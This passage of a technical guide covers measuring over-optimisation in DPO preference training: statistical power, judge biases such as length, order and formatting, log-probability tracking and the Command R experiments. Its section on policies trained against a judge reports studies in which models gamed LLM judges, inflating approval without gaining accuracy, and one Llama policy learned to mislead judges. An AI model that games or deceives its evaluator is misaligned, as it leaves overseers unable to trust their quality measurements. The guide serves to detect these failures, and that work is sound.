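Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 3-point fall would be only 1.3 standard errors and the result would be inconclusive. Accounting for the pairing makes the fall 2.0 standard errors, which is borderline significant.

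*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores, so pairing roughly halves the number of prompts each checkpoint needs.

| True fall in win rate | Prompts per checkpoint, different prompts | Prompts in total, same prompts with correlation 0.5 |
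|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 200 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 2,180 |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 4,910 |

Wang's data all came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the correlation for judged win rates could differ. A team can calculate that correlation from the verdicts at two early checkpoints and then decide how many prompts to use.

Generating several answers to each prompt reduces another source of noise, the randomness of the policy's own sampling. In an example from Miller, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts. Averaging two answers per prompt cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. The reduction can never exceed two-thirds in this example, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts. With 512 answers in total, one answer to each of 512 prompts gives a standard error of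 2.2 points, compared with 2.6 for two answers to each of 256. For a single win rate, it is therefore better to add new prompts than to repeat old ones. For a paired difference between similar checkpoints, repeated answers can be nearly as good, because the pairing has already removed most of the variation between prompts.

A team that samples several answers per prompt must average them within each prompt before calculating the standard error. Treating 256 prompts with four answers each as 1,024 independent results makes the standard error too small. Treating related prompts as independent, such as several questions about the same document, has the same effect. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with paraphrases by resampling whole questions, keeping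 all versions of a question together. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the 3.1-point standard error above, the real figure would be between 5 and 8 points.

A smooth curve can still be imprecise. When every measurement uses the same prompts, they all share the accidental features of that set, so the points can line up neatly even though another set would give a different result. Wang makes this criticism of training curves in general, but adds that the curve is a fair guide when randomness in the answers is the larger source of noise. In his example, two coding models start from the same checkpoint and then train differently. A paired comparison on 500 problems put the difference between them at 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints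 raised this to 3.5. This works well for comparing two long stretches of training, but it can flatten a narrow peak.

### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

The highest point on a noisy curve is usually there partly by luck. Suppose that ten checkpoints have the same true win rate, and that each measurement has an independent standard error of 3.1 points. On average, the highest of the ten measurements will be 4.8 points above the true value. The last checkpoint is not selected for its high score, so on average the curve will appear to fall by almost 5 points from its peak even though the true win rate is constant. If the checkpoints are measured on the same prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this false fall shrinks to about 3.4 points.

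Testing every pair of checkpoints creates a similar problem. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two pairs would look significantly different by chance even if all ten checkpoints were equal. *evalci* can correct for this with Holm's procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one misses its threshold. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it makes small real falls in win rate harder to detect.

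Measuring again is simpler and usually more powerful. The team uses the first set of prompts to choose the apparent peak, then compares that checkpoint with the last one on the reserve prompts. The luck that produced the original peak doesn't carry over to the new measurement, and the team has only one comparison to test. The second result is the one to report, because the first overstates both the peak and the fall.

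### What a measured fall establishes

If the win rate falls again on the reserve prompts, the policy's answers have become worse by the judge's standard, because only the policy has changed. The comparison answers, judging prompt, sampling settings and judge have all stayed the same. The result also applies beyond the test prompts if they are a fair sample of the requests that matter. If the training loss was still improving, the fall is over-optimisation as far as the judge can measure it, and the team has good reason to prefer the earlier checkpoint. The result doesn't show whether people would agree with the judge.

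The evidence applies to one run, which is enough for deciding which checkpoint to keep. A claim about DPO in general needs several runs, because a different random seed or order of the training data could move the peak.

The judge can also compare the two checkpoints' answers directly. If the true preference for the earlier checkpoint is 53% to 47%, detecting it takes about 2,180 prompts, the same as a paired 3-point fall with a correlation of 0.5. Direct comparison is a useful check because the judge may prefer the later checkpoint's answers head to head even though they win less often against the reference model. In that case the fall in win rate depends on the choice of comparison answer, and the team should read some answers before discarding the later checkpoint.

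Failing to find a fall is much weaker evidence. If a paired comparison on 256 prompts gives a change in win rate of −1 point with a standard error of 3.1, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 5. A team that wants to rule out a 3-point fall therefore has to judge more prompts.

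## What a judged win rate can miss

A judged win rate can rise even when the policy isn't improving, because the judge may make systematic errors. Using more prompts reduces random errors but doesn't correct systematic ones. The risk is greatest when the judge shares its errors with the reward model or the preference labels, because training then pushes the policy towards answers that the judge overrates.

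### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a fraction e of prompts, at random. If the true win rate is w, the judged win rate is

e + (1 − 2e)w.

With a judge error rate of e = 0.2, a true win rate of 60% is judged as 56%, and 50% stays at 50%. A real fall of 10 points therefore shows up as a fall of 6, and detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many prompts. But as long as e is below one half and doesn't change during the run, the judged win rate rises and falls with the true one, and both peak at the same checkpoint.

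Errors linked to something that training changes can move the peak or remove it. Suppose a reward model and a judge both overrate long answers. For every 100 words by which the policy's answer exceeds the reference model's, the reward model adds 0.6 to its score and the judge adds 0.4. True quality is best when the answers have grown by 50 words, then returns to where it started. The Bradley-Terry model gives these win rates against the reference model:

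| Extra words | Gain in true quality | Proxy reward | True win rate | Judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 60% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 57% | 67% |
| 200 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 50% | 69% |

The judged win rate never falls, although the last checkpoint is no better than the model before training. Judging ten times as many prompts would reduce the noise in the win rate but not the judge's bias. That bias can hide the decline even if it is weaker than the reward model's. True quality falls fastest between the last two checkpoints, by 0.3 for 100 extra words, so any length bonus above 0.3 per 100 words hides the whole decline.

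The bias does harm here because answer length changes during the run. If every checkpoint produced answers of the same length, each would get the same bonus and the win rate would still peak at the right checkpoint. A bias can also create a false decline, for example if the judge penalises detailed answers that users find helpful. Plotting features such as length and formatting against training steps is therefore a useful first check, and it doesn't need a judge.

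### Length and style

Length is the best-known bias, partly because preference training so often makes answers longer. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced tools for studying preference training with simulated annotators, which are language models used in place of human labellers. Best-of-16 sampling raised the average length of the starting model's answers from 278 to 570 characters. Crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and simulated annotators 64%. Both groups also favoured answers containing lists, crowdworkers 69% of the time and simulated annotators 63%.

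These figures show that length can affect a comparison between models, but not how much of the preference is a mistake, since a longer answer may also be more complete. When the researchers told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, it won 61% of simulated comparisons with an older OpenAI model. Without that limit, it won 89% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a slightly different simulated annotator.

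AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for verbosity. A team can make a simple adjustment of this kind to its own verdicts by fitting

log-odds of a win = a + b × (difference in length),

with a separate a for each checkpoint and one b for the whole run. The estimated win rate at equal length is then σ(a). In the example above, if length is unrelated to quality among answers from the same checkpoint, the fit gives a b of about 0.4 per 100 words and a corrected win rate of about 50% for the last checkpoint. If longer answers are better because they cover more of what the user asked, the correction removes some real improvement. It is worth plotting both versions. If they peak at the same checkpoint, length is probably not responsible for the result.

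A length correction doesn't fix the judge's other errors. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that a model returning the same irrelevant text to every instruction had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Its uncorrected win rate was 76.9%, and the correction raised it because the text was short.

Developers can also penalise length during training. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The penalty changed the relationship between win rate and KL, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse. The penalised model did better on length-corrected win rates, but at small KL it did worse than the model trained without the penalty.

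The researchers changed the training objective but not the judge, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the decline the judge's preference for length had hidden. It does show that a policy can over-optimise in other ways when its length is controlled. A further analysis is consistent with this, as length explained less of the implicit reward in larger models than in the smallest one, and less in runs that moved further from the reference model than in runs that stayed close to it. A length correction may therefore miss much of what goes wrong late in a run.

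Formatting can distort a win rate in the same way. Suppose a judge picks the answer with a list in 63% of the comparisons where only one answer has a list, and none of this preference reflects better content. If the policy's answer is the only one with a list in 10% of comparisons early in training and 50% later, the change in formatting alone raises the win rate by about 5 points. To test for this, a team can take a sample of comparisons, strip headings, bullets and bold type from both answers, and judge them again. For a recipe or a set of instructions, though, the list may be a real improvement.

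A confident tone is harder to remove than formatting because it is part of the wording. The legal reasoning model described earlier came to sound more like a lawyer while its accuracy fell, and stripping the formatting from its answers would have done little to change how they sounded. Tone has less influence on the verdict when the judging prompt names specific requirements.

### Answer order and related models

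Dubois and colleagues randomised the order of answers because their simulated annotators tended to prefer whichever came first. Even with random order, position bias pulls the win rate towards 50%, and this effect can grow during training. Suppose order decides 10% of verdicts at an early checkpoint and 40% at a later one, while the policy wins 65% of the remaining comparisons both times. The win rate then falls from 63.5% to 59%. Order may decide more verdicts because the answers have become closer in quality, or only because the judge finds them harder to tell apart. The team can judge a sample of pairs in both orders at every checkpoint to see how many verdicts depend on order, then read some of those pairs.

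The same annotators also preferred text from the model they ran on. In a single training run, this is a problem if the policy becomes more like the judge, which can happen when a model from the judge's family wrote the preferred responses or chose which responses were preferred. The resemblance then inflates the policy's win rate by a growing amount as training continues.

The usual remedy is a judge from a different model family that neither wrote nor labelled the preference data. Giving the same model several different prompts is a weaker check. Dubois and colleagues used 13 simulated annotators built on GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, with different prompts and examples, and most of the disagreement among them came from differences between the underlying models. A team that wants to check where its curve peaks should therefore try a different model before a different prompt.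 The new judge will still share any biases that language models have in common.

### Weak comparison answers and rare failures

Comparison answers that are too easy to beat can hide a decline in the policy, and very strong ones also make small changes hard to detect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy whose quality is 3.0 above that of its comparison answers wins 95.3% of the time, and it still wins 92.4% if its quality drops by 0.5. When the win rate is close to 100%, the judge may also be deciding on obvious faults in the weaker answers, which give little information about whether the policy has become slightly worse.

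This problem tends to grow during a successful run, because each improvement brings the policy closer to the ceiling. The team can then rescore the policy's saved answers against those of a stronger model, or compare checkpoints directly with each other.

Rare failures are hard to see in any win rate, because even the worst answer counts as only one loss. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons, and further training makes it give dangerous advice on 1% of prompts without changing its other answers. If it loses all of those comparisons, its win rate falls to 59.4%. It would fall just as far if those answers lost by only a small margin. An average reward score at least falls further when the failures are more severe.

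Serious failures need a separate count. A team can ask the judge to flag false claims, dangerous advice or unjustified refusals, separately from choosing the better answer, and then read the flagged answers. If a reliable check finds no failures in n independently sampled answers, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 answers, that limit is about 0.3%. This assumes that the judge recognises failures, so people should also read some of the answers it didn't flag.

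### Agreement with people

Before relying on a judge, teams often check its agreement with people. Dubois and colleagues report that one GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators about as often as humans agreed with each other, 65% against 66%. In their more detailed results, however, 65% is the figure for the pool of 13 simulated annotators, and one of the GPT-4 prompts reaches 68%. Each figure measures agreement with the majority vote of three crowdworkers, and on either account the simulated annotators did about as well as an individual person.

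The researchers then tested whether training on simulated labels gave the same results as training on human ones. The starting policy, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, had answered each of 10,000 instructions twice. Crowdworkers labelled these pairs of answers. The pool of 13 labelled them too, with a quarter of its verdicts reversed at random to imitate human inconsistency. The single GPT-4 prompt also labelled them, at temperature 0 and with much less variability. The researchers trained reward models on each set of labels, then optimised against them with PPO, best-of-n and fine-tuning on best-of-n answers.

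When humans labelled the data and evaluated the results, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. The noisy pool reproduced that pattern. When GPT-4 did both tasks, there was no sign of over-optimisation. In that setup, choosing the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO, which contradicted the human results. A team relying on the GPT-4 experiment would have concluded that it could optimise for much longer.

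Most of the difference comes from the labels rather than from GPT-4 as an evaluator. In a follow-up with best-of-n, the researchers found that randomly reversing labels accounted for most of the over-optimisation. Without the reversals, win rates kept rising, even with the pool of 13. Random reversals degrade the reward model, which leaves more errors to exploit. The researchers reversed 25% of the labels because that was the lowest rate they tried that produced over-optimisation; 17.5% was too low. The resemblance to the human curve is therefore partly a result of that choice.

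GPT-4 can detect a decline when it only evaluates and does not supply the training signal, as in the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues. The training signal there came from human labels, which could still share some biases with GPT-4.

Another comparison in AlpacaFarm raises a more serious concern about model judges. When the pool of simulated annotators did the judging, PPO on the pool's labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people judged, the best policy trained this way won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the starting model. Each human win rate came from 805 instructions and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is too small to explain the missing 10-point gain. In human evaluations, PPO reached 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% with human labels. Simulated labels can therefore produce real improvement, but here the pool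 greatly overstated the gain from training on its own labels.

Simulated evaluation can still rank methods much as human evaluation does. Across 11 systems, the ranking from the simulated pipeline had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the human one. The correlation was still 0.94 among only the systems that the researchers had trained themselves. A judge that ranks methods this accurately is useful for deciding which of them deserve a more expensive test.

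That correlation doesn't show that a judge can find the peak within one run. The researchers trained each of their methods on simulated labels for the simulated ranking and again on human labels for the human ranking, so they tested whether conclusions about methods carry over after retraining. The systems' win rates in human comparisons also ranged from 6.5% for an untuned LLaMA to 69.8% for GPT-4, while neighbouring checkpoints are much closer. The best training settings carried over less well than the ranking of methods. The researchers settled on a KL penalty of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, partly because the two reward models used different scales.

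A judge's scores can correlate fairly well with reference scores across a whole dataset even when its judgments on individual prompts are poor. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked a dated snapshot of GPT-5 to score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the dataset, but choosing the answer it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

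Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to low scores for all four answers, and these tended to be the same prompts for the judge and the reference. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave identical scores to 67% of the pairs of answers. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge ties them all, one has to be picked at random, and its expected quality is about 0.74.

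Asking the judge which of two answers was better, instead of having it score each separately, reduced ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 matched pairs and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. Including 500 pairs with a deliberately bad answer made these results look better, and the improvement was less consistent when the judge had to choose from four answers. When the separate scores had tied, the judge's direct choice was correct 94% of the time if the answers differed greatly in quality and 66% if they differed slightly.

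Landesberg studied selection among finished answers and did not measure training. The result still supports tracking a run with pairwise verdicts rather than averages of separate scores. It also supports testing a judge on pairs of answers to the same prompt, including many from neighbouring checkpoints, and reporting how often the judge picks the better one. Agreement over a mix of good and terrible answers is weak evidence of how well a judge can do that.

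### Policies trained against a judge

Some developers train on a judge's verdicts, using them either to label preference pairs or to reward answers during reinforcement learning. Training then directly rewards the policy for features that raise the judge's rating without making the answer better. Researchers can easily measure the damage on questions with known answers by comparing how often the judge approves the policy's answers with how often they are correct.

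Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own judgments of its answers to school maths problems. The model generated several answers to each problem and judged them without access to the solutions, and DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of its answers judged correct on 1,319 test questions had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share actually correct had stayed at about 20%. A control run that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy slightly without inflating the judge's approval rate, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts.

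The possible size of such a gap depends on how often the policy is wrong:

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. It could grow large in the main experiment because the answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept the policy's accuracy low. Versions that could reason in writing started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and their gap after training was only about 9 to 13 points.

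Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after training. The false-positive rate of a Llama judge rose from 48% to 57%, and that of a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%. Even a rule requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to approve an answer let through 65% of the wrong ones, up from 44%. Much of this came from each judge's own high false-positive rate, but the judges also shared some errors. In one of the study's three runs, all three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. In a separate test on programming problems, using a judge to choose the best of 16 programs widened the gap between its approval rate and the actual pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points without any training, while the pass rate hardly changed.

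In Zhou's test on 128 questions, telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject doubtful answers left its false-positive rate at 0.719. The rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. A Llama judge improved in much the same way. A judge that reaches its own answer independently accepts a wrong one only if it makes exactly the same mistake. This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem, and on the programming problems, writing a solution first made the weakest judge slightly worse.

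The method also needs an answer that the judge can match exactly, and a request for advice or a short story has no such answer. A team could ask the judge to write down what a good answer must contain before it reads any answers, but Zhou leaves such extensions for future work. A team can more easily include some questions with known answers in the evaluation set, keeping those answers out of training and away from the judge. If the judge's approval rises on these questions but accuracy doesn't, the win rate on open-ended questions is less trustworthy.

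A better judge seems to limit the damage, but the reason isn't yet clear. A judge may fail when the policy comes close to it in ability, or the judge's own accuracy may matter most, whatever the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges' approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on held-out questions never rose more than 4 points above its starting level.

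Accuracy fell sharply with weak judges. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% against one judge and to 2% against another, while each judge's approval rate rose to nearly 100%. Against the strongest judge, its accuracy stayed at 33%. That judge still accepted a wrong answer from the larger policy in which every step was correct except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

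The extent of the exploitation correlated at −0.69 with how well the judge could separate right from wrong answers before training, and at −0.30 with the gap in ability between judge and policy. With only 12 combinations, the difference between these figures could be due to chance. The judge does not fully explain the smaller policy's lack of progress, because training that policy on correct answers produced no clear gain either, whereas the larger policy improved by about 5 points. Judges of similar size also differed a great deal. Against those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, policies learned to exploit between 37% and 85% of the room for additional false positives. Testing a judge on known answers before training is therefore more informative than checking its parameter count.

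For open-ended requests, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the closest equivalent to the gold-reward experiments. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained three policies against those judges. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the policies followed the usual pattern: most reached the maximum training score of 9, while their gold-judge scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

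Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring gave a very different curve. Their scores from the gold judge kept rising, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. A team using the gold judge to look for over-optimisation would have found none. But when the researchers read the answers of a policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B, they found it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked. Changing the judging prompt to counter this behaviour didn't solve the problem.

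The policy also deceived a judge that wasn't used in its training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. On difficult general prompts the policy scored only 39%, but another version, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86%. These figures include the benchmark's style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The two other starting policies didn't do as well, so the result isn't inevitable. Both deceived judges came from OpenAI, so it is unclear how well the deception would carry over to another developer's model.

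The small judges' agreement with the gold judge was a poor predictor of how training against them would turn out. A non-reasoning judge given a list of criteria for each request reached 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and a reasoning judge reached 89.3. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judge still got worse by the gold judge's standard, while those trained against the reasoning judge kept scoring higher with the gold judge. The gold judge had written the criteria without seeing the policy's answers. This is a reason for caution about using prepared criteria in place of the independent solution that worked so well in maths.

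Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy and consistently found the same misleading strategy, which the scores had not revealed. Reading even a handful would have been enough to notice the problem.

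## Tracking log-probabilities during training

Log-probabilities of known responses don't depend on a judge, so a persuasive style can't inflate them. They also take so little compute that they can be recorded every 50 updates. They are harder to interpret than a win rate, because a policy can give better answers while the preferred responses in the dataset become less likely.

### What to log on held-out pairs

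The measurements need a few hundred preference pairs that the policy hasn't trained on. In one forward pass, the policy takes a prompt and response and returns the probability of each token in the response, given the text before it. If a response has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, their log-probabilities add up to −3.32, an average of −0.83 per token.

Teams should log both the sum and the average of each response's token log-probabilities. DPO trains on the sum, with no correction for length, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. The average makes responses of different lengths comparable, but the gap between averages can change when the loss doesn't. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 50, and each loses 10 nats. The DPO margin stays the same,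 but the preferred response has lost 0.05 nats per token and the rejected one 0.2, so a plot of averages shows the gap growing by 0.15.

An average can also hide a large change in a few tokens. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), outlier tokens account for a significant part of the fall in response likelihoods under preference training. If two tokens in a 200-token response drop from a probability of 0.5 to 0.0001, the response loses 17 nats, but its per-token average falls by only 0.085. Logging the largest single-token fall reveals such drops. An average across pairs can hide large changes in the same way, since a mean fall of 10 nats could come from every pair losing 10 or from a tenth of them losing 100 while the rest stay the same.

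| Quantity | How to compute it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of each response | Sum and average over its tokens | One forward pass through the policy |
| Log-probability margin | Preferred minus rejected | Nothing more |
| Implicit reward | β × (policy's sum − reference model's sum) | One pass through the reference model, stored for the whole run |
| Ranking accuracy | Share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward | Nothing more |
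| Top-k mass | Total probability of the k likeliest next tokens, averaged over positions | The same forward pass, or samples |
| Top-k entropy | Evenness of the probabilities among those k tokens | The same forward pass, or samples |
| KL from the reference model | Average log-ratio on the policy's own answers | Samples |

The top-k measures can be computed at token positions in held-out responses or in the policy's own answers. Held-out responses require no sampling, because the forward pass that scores them already gives the full next-token distribution at each position. The policy's own answers must be sampled, but measuring on them describes the text that users would receive. The two sources can give different results, so a team should use the same one throughout the run.

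Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical. Every implicit reward should therefore be zero, and the DPO loss should be 0.693. Any other values point to a bug, such as counting prompt tokens as part of the response in only one of the models.

### How both responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. In the following example, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −100.

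| | Preferred | Rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 | −100 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred rises | −90 | −110 | +1 and −1 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both fall | −110 | −130 | −1 and −3 | 2 | 0.127 |

The loss improves by the same amount in the last two rows, but in the last row the policy has become about 22,000 times less likely to give the preferred response.

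DPO tries to raise the preferred response and lower the rejected one, but both changes act on the same parameters. Let g_p and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in parameter space that raise each of them fastest. A small gradient-descent step on one pair moves the parameters along g_p − g_r. To a first approximation, this changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

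preferred: |g_p|² − g_p·g_r

rejected: g_p·g_r − |g_r|².

Suppose g_p has length 1, g_r has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their dot product is then 1.6. The log-probability of the preferred response changes by −0.6 and that of the rejected response by −2.4, so both fall while the margin grows by 1.8. The preferred response loses probability whenever the dot product g_p·g_r is larger than |g_p|².

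*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) interprets this overlap as a rough measure of how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. The overlap can change during training. In the paper's example run, the log-probability of preferred responses rose slowly and then declined, while that of rejected responses fell throughout.

Several experiments have found that the log-probability of preferred responses can fall even as the margin over rejected responses grows. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 on average and that of rejected responses by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. IPO increased the margin by 8.48 and lowered the preferred responses by only 0.95. The paper's own method, which lowers a rejected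 response's probability less strongly once it is already very unlikely, also increased the margin by 8.48, but raised the preferred responses by 1.17. A team that logged only the margin couldn't distinguish this run from the IPO run.

The fall can continue long after the loss has stopped improving noticeably. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-2 Medium trained on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs, far longer than a normal run:

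| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

If β were 0.1, the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses would have widened enough by epoch 100 to reduce the loss on a typical pair to about 0.014. Both log-probabilities kept falling because the DPO loss never quite reaches zero, so every update still pushes them further apart.

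A falling log-probability can also still be above its starting value. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO on a model that handles images and text. The implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first, declined markedly after step 1,000 and ended at about +2, compared with −25 for rejected responses. An implicit reward of zero marks the reference model's level, so the policy still gave the preferred responses more probability than the reference model did.

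### When a fall is expected

Rafailov and colleagues give a reason not to treat every fall as a fault. Before preference training, developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses. If it has learned to produce similar responses, then averaging over the preferred responses is roughly the same as averaging over the reference model's own samples. This gives

average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

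The quantity on the right is minus the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses, while the KL on the horizontal axis of the earlier plots averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL starts at zero and becomes positive when the policy changes, so the average log-ratio must fall. If β is 0.1 and the average implicit reward of preferred responses is −1, the average log-ratio is −10 and the forward KL is about 10 nats.

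The researchers then plotted their summarisation models' win rates against the square root of this forward KL, estimated on held-out preferred responses. Win rates rose at first, then declined as the forward KL grew. The log-probability of preferred responses fell during both the rise and the decline, so a fall alone doesn't show whether a policy has passed its peak win rate.

How well this reading applies depends on how closely the reference model matches the preferred responses. The exact relation is

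average log-ratio = KL(data ‖ π_ref) − KL(data ‖ π),

where "data" means the distribution that the preferred responses come from. If the reference model matches that distribution, the first term is zero and the approximation above holds. If a different model wrote the preferred responses, the first term may be large. The policy can then move closer to the preferred responses than the reference model was, and the average log-ratio can rise. This could explain the positive implicit reward in the *ACPO* run. Before dismissing a fall as normal, a team should therefore check whether the reference model was fine-tuned on responses like these.

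The estimate is also practical because it gives a distance from the reference model without generating any text. A team can record the forward KL at which the judged win rate peaked in one run and use it as a rough warning threshold in later runs with the same data and starting model. If either changes, the team would have to find the value again.

Ranking accuracy and the training loss are even less useful for finding the peak. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO had a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models were better at both ranking responses and writing summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, there was no visible relationship. The loss was no better at predicting win rates. One reason, given in *Preference learning made easy* (2025), is that a policy can rank the two known responses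 more accurately while giving more probability to poor responses outside the dataset.

### The Command R experiments

The most detailed study of likelihood and answer quality is *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Shi, Land and colleagues (2024). They trained two of Cohere's instruction-tuned Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and Hinge. Hinge is a version of SLiC with an added term that penalises the model when preferred responses become less likely than under the reference model. They tried six settings of each method's main parameter.

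One dataset was UltraFeedback, a public collection from which the researchers used 62,600 training pairs. The other was a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs, which included conversations in several languages, code and safety examples. The researchers trained for no more than one epoch, or about 1,960 updates on UltraFeedback, and monitored training every 50 updates. They reported the average log-probability per token on held-out responses, without subtracting the reference model's value.

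The researchers measured quality by having the policies answer 433 prompts and comparing the answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other models. A closed reward model scored each answer, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between two answers' scores into a "win probability". The paper describes this as a form of LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, although no GPT model chose between the answers.

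The average win probability can differ from a judged win rate. If the policy's score were 0.2 higher on every prompt, its average win probability would be 55%, but a judge that always picked the higher-scoring response would give it a win rate of 100%. Using probabilities reduces the noise from close comparisons, but the result depends on the scale of the reward model's scores and on any biases in the reward model.

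Win probability was highest at middling likelihoods. On UltraFeedback, a quadratic fit of win probability against the log-probability of preferred responses had 24.42% less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 25.78% less for the larger one. The correlations reported for the same plots imply about 100 points for the smaller model and 50 for the larger. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but with that many independent points, the extra term would rarely reduce the error so much by chance. The points weren't independent, though, because many came from the same runs, and the fits also pooled three training methods. The evidence is therefore stronger for a peak at middling likelihoods than for the exact shape of the curve.

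Making preferred responses as likely as possible and rejected ones as unlikely as possible didn't give the best results. Very large gaps between their log-probabilities coincided with falling win probabilities, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 updates, about halfway through the epoch. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Its correlation with the log-probability of preferred responses was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one, neither significantly different from zero.

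Shi and colleagues also added a loss term that directly rewards a high likelihood for preferred responses. The term had little effect on win probability when it barely changed the likelihood. Among the 35-billion-parameter models, runs with similar likelihoods tended to have similar win-probability curves. These results suggest that the term affects quality mainly through the likelihood, and that using it to keep the likelihood as high as possible can make the policy worse.

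Higher likelihood was associated with better factual recall. The researchers tested this on 3,610 questions from NaturalQuestionsOpen and 7,993 from TriviaQA, scoring answers by how many words they shared with a short reference answer, which favours brevity. When asked where Dakar is, a high-likelihood model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%, while a model with middling likelihood correctly described the city's location and scored 8.7%. Using GPT-4o to mark the smaller model's NaturalQuestionsOpen answers raised the scores but left a similar trend, so brevity alone doesn't explain the trend. A checkpoint that is best for open-ended requests may therefore be worse at recalling facts than an earlier one.

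The researchers think lower likelihood helps with open-ended requests because it makes the answers more varied. Policies with lower likelihoods did use a wider range of word sequences across their answers, and win probability rose with this variety early in training. But in some runs variety kept increasing after win probability had begun to fall, so variety can't be used to measure quality.

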